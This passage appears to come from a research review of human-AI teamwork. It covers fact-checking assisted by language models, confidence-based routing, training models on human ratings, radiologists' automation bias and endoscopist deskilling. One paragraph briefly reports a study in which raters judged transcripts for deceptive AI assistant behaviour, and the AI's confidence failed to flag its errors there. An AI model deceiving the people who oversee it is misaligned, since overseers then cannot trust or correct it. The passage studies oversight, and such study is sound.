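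Earlier research makes the benefit more credible. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check claims written to fool fact-checkers. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time, and those who read an explanation from the ChatGPT of the time, which included its verdict, were right 74% of the time. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people with no help. Showing people both the passages and the explanation was no better than showing the passages alone.

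People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. Evidence also slowed raters in the DeepMind experiment, where every form of help made them take longer than they did unaided. An employer who pays by the hour therefore has a reason to prefer explanations, even though they cause more over-reliance than passages do.

Evidence also has to be easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people opened at least one of a chatbot's linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and could open two source documents in the same window. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also explained itself.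 An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence that would expose its mistakes. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

In the debate version, raters saw one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of unaided raters. They did not over-rely on the AI, but the debate also didn't help them when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the debate, since it had twice as much text as the next longest version and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence about debate as a general method.

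Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment still over-relied on them when offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters did better with the bonus on the sentences that the AI got wrong, rating 67.1% of them correctly compared with 61.4% without it. With the bonus, the advantage of evidence over no help shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant, which suggested that people who try harder may need the evidence less.

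### From 89.3% to 91.3%

The ten-group comparison had too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so the researchers reran the evidence version with 264 people. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Sending the doubtful sentences to these raters raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated them.

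Evidence probably accounts for only part of that two-point rise. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, while the 91.3% came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. Many of these raters may have had practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The ten-group comparison is fairer because those groups worked over the same period, and in it evidence added six points per rater. Six points on 15% of the sentences comes to about 0.9 points overall, though majority voting could have increased the gain.

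### When the raters had practised

For the final wave, the researchers went back to the same pool of people, who by then had more experience from earlier rounds of this task and from fact-checking for other teams. About 470 people took part in each of four experiments covering all 1,918 sentences, with the same AI rater as before.

Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the ten-group comparison. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its judgment and confidence, did worse than unaided raters on the doubtful sentences, at 70.0%.

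| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences, final wave |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing to unaided people | 90.3% |
| Routing to people with evidence | 90.5% |
| Routing to people with evidence, reasoning and judgment | 89.3% |
| Routing to people with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", so designers must keep adapting the assistance and the threshold. Their results support adapting the assistance, but the best thresholds hardly moved. The results also do not show that complementarity faded, since routing to unaided people beat the AI by 1.6 points in the first wave and by 2.6 in the last. The team became stronger because the people improved, and the AI's help lost its value as they needed it less.

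Practice is a plausible cause of the improvement, but the study cannot establish this because the researchers did not randomly assign how much practice people got. Those who came back may have been better or keener than those who dropped out. The final experiments also all used the same sentences, and people could take part in more than one, so some may have remembered evidence from an assisted session when they later worked unaided. That would make evidence look less useful than it was. In a cleaner test, researchers would recruit newcomers and experienced raters at the same time and randomly assign each person to work with or without evidence.

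The size of the improvement is also uncertain for majority votes. In the final wave, the unaided majority was right on 85.8% of all sentences. The paper's main text gives 80.6% for the first wave, but its appendix gives 84.7%, so the rise was either about five points or about one.

Raters' unaided accuracy rose over the waves of the project, which is a counterexample to the idea that working alongside an AI must weaken people's skills. But the researchers did not compare raters who had often used the AI's help with raters who never had, so the help may have sped up the learning, slowed it or made no difference.

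### Routing with newer models

Follow-up studies by overlapping teams had less success with models newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, science, long documents and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The AI alone was right on 68.9% and the best routing rule on 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

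One reason is that people were right on only 49.9% of the questions. They corrected the AI on 8.9%, which capped the possible gain at 8.9 points. The AI's low confidence was also a poor guide to where people could correct it. On the questions where it was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%. These were mostly questions that were hard for everyone, whereas low confidence in the DeepMind study had picked out sentences that people could still judge fairly well.

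On the questions about deception, raters read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was about as confident in its wrong judgments as in its right ones (AUC about 0.5), so rescaling its confidence cannot help identify the wrong ones. This is a serious gap, since spotting deceptive AI is one of the tasks for which researchers most want human oversight.

Routing has continued to help more in fact-checking, though not with every model. Shi and colleagues tested routing on 240 factual questions that require web searches. People were right on 80.4%, Sonnet 4.6 on 81.2% and Gemini 3 Flash on 89.2%. The best rule for choosing between people and Sonnet reached 86.2%, a significant gain of five points over Sonnet alone. With the same human answers and Gemini, which was further ahead of people, the best rule gained only 0.4 points over Gemini alone.

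Candidate answers can also make raters much less accurate. On the same questions, raters who saw candidate answers that Sonnet had produced without searching the web were 53.3% accurate, compared with 80.4% for unaided raters. The groups may have differed in other ways, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point gap. The raters who saw Sonnet's answers were choosing among an AI's guesses when they could have looked for evidence themselves.

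### Training an AI on human ratings

AI developers use human ratings to train models as well as test them. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If raters approve false sentences, the model learns to produce more like them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving raters help from AI, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it, in which case the ratings would reflect only the AI's opinion.

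The DeepMind experiment can be used to estimate how often an AI's errors get past human raters. Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so when a rater and the AI both mislabelled one, they had almost always made the same mistake. This happened on 38.5% of the AI's errors when raters worked unaided, 36% when they had evidence, and about 55% when they saw the AI's reasoning and judgment.

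Collecting more ratings does not remove such errors, and may add to them. A majority vote is more accurate than individual raters only when each is right more than half the time. Suppose five people independently rate each sentence the AI got wrong, and each has the same chance of being right on every one. If that chance is 64%, the accuracy of raters with evidence, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. If it is 45%, the accuracy of raters who saw the reasoning and judgment, the majority would be right only about 41% of the time. In that case, the vote would accept more of the AI's mistakes than a single rater would, and a model trained on the result would learn those mistakes as if people had independently confirmed them.

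A developer can detect this only if it knows the right answers for at least some of the sentences. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as AI systems approach or exceed the ability of the experts who now supply them. Without them, a developer could see that raters agree with the AI more often when they have its help, but couldn't tell whether the raters had become more accurate or had started to copy the AI.

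## Radiologists whose disagreement with an AI fell by more than half

Hospitals, like developers who train models on human ratings, can't tell from rising agreement with an AI whether people's judgment has improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) documented a large rise in agreement, using 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of an American academic health system. The sites began using an AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, so the records cover work with and without it.

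A clot in the lungs, or pulmonary embolism, kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. When doctors suspect a clot, they order a CT scan with a dye that makes the blood vessels appear bright white. The radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark areas inside the vessels, where a clot is blocking the dye.

The AI sorts each scan into "clot" or "no clot". When it flags a clot, the software moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert previews the most suspicious cross-section, with a heat map over the suspected clot. When the AI finds no clot, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey marker. The radiologist makes the diagnosis in both cases. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI served mostly as a second opinion and rarely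 changed which patient came first.

### From 30 rejections in 100 flags to 12

In the first year, radiologists reported no clot in about 30% of the cases where the AI had flagged one. By the second year this had fallen to 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

Over the whole period with the AI, radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap could also arise because about 90% of scans show no clot. Suppose two readers never see each other's answers, make independent errors, and each find 93% of clots and correctly clear 98.8% of the other scans. The second reader would agree with 98% of the first one's negatives and 83% of the positives. The fall in rejections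 over time is therefore better evidence of changed behaviour than the gap between the two rates.

Individual radiologists differed widely. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later returned to their own judgment. However, small samples probably exaggerate these differences, since a radiologist who rejects one flag out of two has a rejection rate of 50%. The 44 radiologists in the quarter with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, so most of them would have had one flagged scan or none. Women rejected a smaller share of flags than men (11.6% and 18.0%), while years of experience made no clear difference.

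The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's key image before signing a report. The table divides 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure of engagement.

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement with the AI's flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who rarely looked at the images behind the AI's flags may have been bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often may have been checking it and finding its mistakes. In that case, opposite habits led to the same 81% agreement. But cause and effect could also run the other way, since a radiologist who doubts a flag has a reason to look at the image behind it. The group with the highest agreement, 91%, was not necessarily the most accurate either, because the study did not establish that about 91% of the flags were real.

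The researchers report that mortality was roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced. This is true of deaths within a year of the scan (11.7% before, 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference about five times its standard error. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the two periods. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. The mortality figures therefore don't show whether the AI was harmful or safe. They are also not sensitive enough to show the effect of radiologists accepting more flags, because that change affected only about 2 scans in 100.

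### Learning or automation bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open why rejections fell. Radiologists may have seen how flagged patients turned out and adjusted their trust to the AI's record, or they may have drifted into automation bias. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed clots and lawsuits.

The rejection rate can't settle the question because it doesn't distinguish real clots from false alarms among the rejected flags. In an invented example, an AI raises 100 flags, of which 85 are real clots and 15 are false alarms. In year one, radiologists reject 30 of them, 15 real and 15 false. In year two, they reject 12, but the rate doesn't show how many of those were real.

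| Of 100 flags | Year one | Year two, if they learned | Year two, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clots accepted | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Real clots rejected | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms rejected | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| False alarms accepted | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Total errors | 15 | 3 | 23 |

Learning cuts the errors from 15 to 3, while deference raises them to 23. If half of the rejected flags were still real in year two, there would be 6 missed clots and 9 accepted false alarms, so the total would stay at 15. A missed clot can kill, while an accepted false alarm can put a healthy person on blood thinners. Even the radiologists who deferred miss fewer clots than in year one, so a hospital that counted only missed clots would see an improvement.

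Radiologists accept 88 flags in both versions of year two, so a hospital can't tell learning from deference by counting diagnosed clots. It could instead ask independent experts to re-read the scans without seeing the AI's answer or the first radiologist's. The experts would need to check both accepted and rejected flags. Among the 88 accepted flags, they would find 3 false alarms if the radiologists had learned and 13 if they had deferred. The hospital would need to repeat this for each year and follow the same radiologists, since staff turnover alone can change an average. It could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans to compare readings with and without the AI, which would reveal any loss of unaided skill.

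Follow-up scans give some evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The published percentages and test statistics imply that only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. On the second scan, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 17 of them, and both found one in 8. Most of these rejections therefore look correct, but a clot can form or dissolve within a month, and patients who need a second scan are not typical.

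Another deployment provides more direct evidence. Radiologists and an AI agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans for lung clots, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. When radiologists rejected the AI's flags, adjudicators sided with them 85.6% of the time, according to DOTmed, a medical equipment news site. At that rate, the 12 rejections in the example would be about 10 false alarms and 2 real clots, which is close to the figures in the learning column. But this deployment involved different radiologists and possibly a different AI, and the result doesn't show whether the radiologists' judgment had changed over time. Reviewing rejected flags also can't reveal the false alarms that radiologists accepted.

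Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill using the staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. Until those estimates are available, the best evidence of automation bias in medicine comes from experiments.

### Mammograms with planted errors

Researchers who choose the AI's output can plant wrong answers and count how many radiologists accept them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

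| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% overall and the very experienced radiologists on about 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion. When a suggestion overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, inexperienced radiologists also moved further towards it than the other two groups did.

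Every reading in this experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the same radiologists would have read those 12 mammograms unaided. A later eye-tracking study compared radiologists' readings with and without AI. Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published it in July 2026 (AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). The 60 test mammograms included 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

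AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39%. The readers' eyes also settled less often and for less time in these cases. This suggests that some readers showed automation bias in the strict sense by searching less carefully once the AI had reported nothing, rather than finding a cancer and then dismissing it.

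Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a small study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

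Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output may not help radiologists much. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed manipulated AI output in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before diagnosing, and changed their diagnosis to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterward, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

Experiments like these measure the damage when the AI is wrong, but not how often the AI is wrong in a clinic. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and contrasts them with the MASAI screening trial, in which readers with AI support found more breast cancers than readers without it.

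### 223 physicians and a meaningless label

To learn when an AI is wrong, people have to notice how their decisions turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments on whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI classification when patients' outcomes contradicted it.

The two experiments involved 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the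 recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
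| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions produced evidence that seemed to support the AI. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. Because the drug worked, about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. To find out that they were wrong, physicians had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups.

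Even a physician who made that comparison from perfect records could not have ruled out a moderate real difference, because with so few patients the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Some trust in the label was therefore reasonable. The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. They left an average of about 25 patients untreated, and 70% of those patients recovered anyway, but the physicians still rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

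Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for people who knew nothing else about the disease or the patient. They did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because the team had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers who saw similar labels without any mention of AI. In the first experiment, physicians' general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this AI's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug.

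The result weakens one argument for the optimistic reading of the lung-clot study, that experience will correct misplaced trust. These physicians saw the outcome of every decision immediately, while radiologists often have to seek it out.

### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

Other evidence suggests that radiologists trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

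The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They described how radiologists combined the two sources with this rule:

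log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The odds of a problem are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when a problem is present than when it is absent. With independent evidence, ideal reasoning would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem, and the AI's output is nine times more likely if the problem is present. The radiologist should move to 69%, but the fitted rule gives only 34%.

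Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would waste some of its help but could not, by itself, make radiologists worse than they were alone. The harm comes from correlation neglect, which means that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI's predicted probability of a problem was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average. Combining the two sources correctly would have lowered those estimates, because they already reflected much of what the AI had detected.

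Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists would take part in at most about half of the cases, even if missing a problem were extremely harmful. The calculation assumes radiologists keep behaving as they do now. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI help.

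### Too little trust on average, too much in the wrong cases

Radiologists can give an AI too little weight and still follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees a 50% chance of a problem, and the AI's output is 50 times more likely if the problem is present than if it is absent. Ideal reasoning would raise that chance to 98%, while the rule from the chest X-ray experiment would raise it to 73%. The radiologist would be underusing the AI but would still report the problem. If a researcher had planted the AI's output as an error, the same decision would count as automation bias.

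The two kinds of experiment therefore measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is wrong, where any trust in it can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over cases in which the AI was usually more accurate than the radiologist, so more trust would have helped. The displays also differed. A reader who sees a probability of 40% can tell that the AI is unsure, while a single suggested category looks equally definite whether it is right or wrong.

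Time spent using the AI may also matter. The chest X-ray radiologists each made between 60 and 240 readings, only some of them with the AI, so their experience with it was closer to the lung-clot radiologists' first year than to their fifth. If radiologists begin by underusing a good AI, at least part of the fall from 30% to 12% was probably an improvement. They could later come to trust the AI too much and accept its false alarms, and the rejection rate would not show when this began.

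An average can also combine people who make opposite mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. If a hospital's radiologists reject 12% of flags, some may still dismiss real clots while others accept whatever the AI marks. Telling all of them to trust the AI more, or all of them to trust it less, would make one of the groups worse.

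## Endoscopists working without AI after working with it

Researchers have tested how endoscopists, the doctors who examine the inside of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, perform without AI after working with it. Nobody ran such a test on the lung-clot radiologists after they had used their AI for years.

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides the tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps. These are growths on the lining, and the endoscopist looks especially for adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The detection aid analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. The aid can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't help find a polyp behind a fold the endoscopist never examined.

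The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients had adenomas, which nobody knows. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. They studied what happens to the rate when doctors who regularly use AI work without it.

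### Four Polish centres

Four endoscopy centres in Poland installed the aid in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the roughly three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to let doctors get used to the aid. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

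Before the AI was installed, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

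The published counts show where the fall happened.

| Centre | Before AI | AI-free days afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, because a centre that did unusually well in one period, partly by luck, will tend to do less well in the next. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at centres that started low, and those fell slightly too. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With only five women in the study, it is impossible to tell whether this difference is related to sex.

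The main objection is that no group of endoscopists went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have lowered the detection rate. Sánchez therefore considers the finding an early signal. Patients in the later period were younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

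Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that a heavier workload might explain the result, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so total workload may have risen much less than this count did. The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients.

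Budzyń and colleagues kept the two periods short so that ordinary changes in skill over the years would not distort the comparison. But three months is very little time for veterans to lose an ability, especially as they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so a lapse in attention is more plausible. The researchers suggest that regular users of AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for AI to draw a box on the screen may keep waiting when they work without it.

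Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that the doctors may have redirected their effort. With AI helping to detect polyps, an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing more of the lining and deciding what to do about each polyp. This could improve care while the AI is on, but it becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish study's research team, in a reply to this and other letters, describes the study as "hypothesis-generating" and calls for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

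### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had a detection aid, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013 between November 2021 and June 2025.

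The outcome was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. The measure relies on the endoscopist's estimate of size, and it excludes the smallest polyps, which account for many of the extra polyps found with AI.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
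|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

All seven inexperienced endoscopists found polyps more often with AI, and their combined improvement was statistically significant. The experienced endoscopists did not benefit. After they stopped using AI, neither group differed significantly from how it had performed before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the trial did not support the idea that using AI improves or erodes people's own skills.

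The inexperienced group's rate of 36.3% in the final phase mostly reflects which doctors did the colonoscopies, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 each in that phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8%.

This group could also have lost some skill without it showing in the results. Its final-phase patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these endoscopists found fewer polyps. The final phase also came 17 months after the first on average, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. Both changes should have raised the detection rate, yet it hardly moved in a comparison that adjusted for differences between doctors but not for these differences between patients.

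For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely for these six doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Three of them had higher rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The choice of outcome may also matter, because if the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same decline.

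### Three years in Yokohama and six trainees in Kraków

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI between 2021 and 2023 to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 40.5% of the first group and 32.4% of the second, as Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*.

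To look for changes in skill, the team kept a running score of the colonoscopies done without AI. The score moved one way when the doctor found an adenoma and the other way when they didn't, so a lasting change in the detection rate would change its slope. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they used AI continued to improve without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no clear improvement or decline.

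*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its team. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were veterans. As in that study, no comparison group worked without AI throughout. Good endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study can't show how much they would have improved without AI.

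Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. They suggest that the aid may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too large to be affected by an aid that mainly helps with small polyps. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. Such differences could also have affected the adenoma rates. The dispute also shows that the adenoma detection rate is a limited measure of AI's value. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that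 AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

People who learn the task with AI may respond differently from people who learned it without. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six new endoscopists from one centre in Kraków did without AI after training. Three had trained with AI and three without. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, a reported difference of 5.3 points (2.9 to 7.6). They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection time was missing for 38% of patients. The researchers suggest that checking the AI's frequent false alarms had taught these endoscopists to look more carefully.

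The confidence interval is narrow because it is based on 6,000 patients, but the study compares only three doctors with three others. Endoscopists differ widely, nobody assigned these six to their training at random, and their mentors may also have differed. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

### What the four studies support

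| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | AI-free days, over about three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | After removal | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | AI-free rooms, over three years | Steady or improving |
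| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | After training | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if not |

Only the Polish study found a decline. Timing alone can't explain it, because the Yokohama doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and for much longer. AI may have affected the Polish doctors in a way that depended on their workplace or habits, or something else may have lowered the rate that winter. Lasting deskilling is possible, but none of these studies demonstrates it. The evidence that AI makes trainees better is no stronger, since it comes from six people.

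A more informative study would install AI at randomly chosen centres first and at the others later, then compare colonoscopies done without AI at both during the same months. Seasonal changes and national policies would affect both groups. The comparison would also show how well doctors would have done if they had never used AI, which testing the same doctors before and after cannot show. Heydari makes this point about learning in general and cites an experiment in which students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse without it than students who had never had it.

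### A benefit that grows as results get worse

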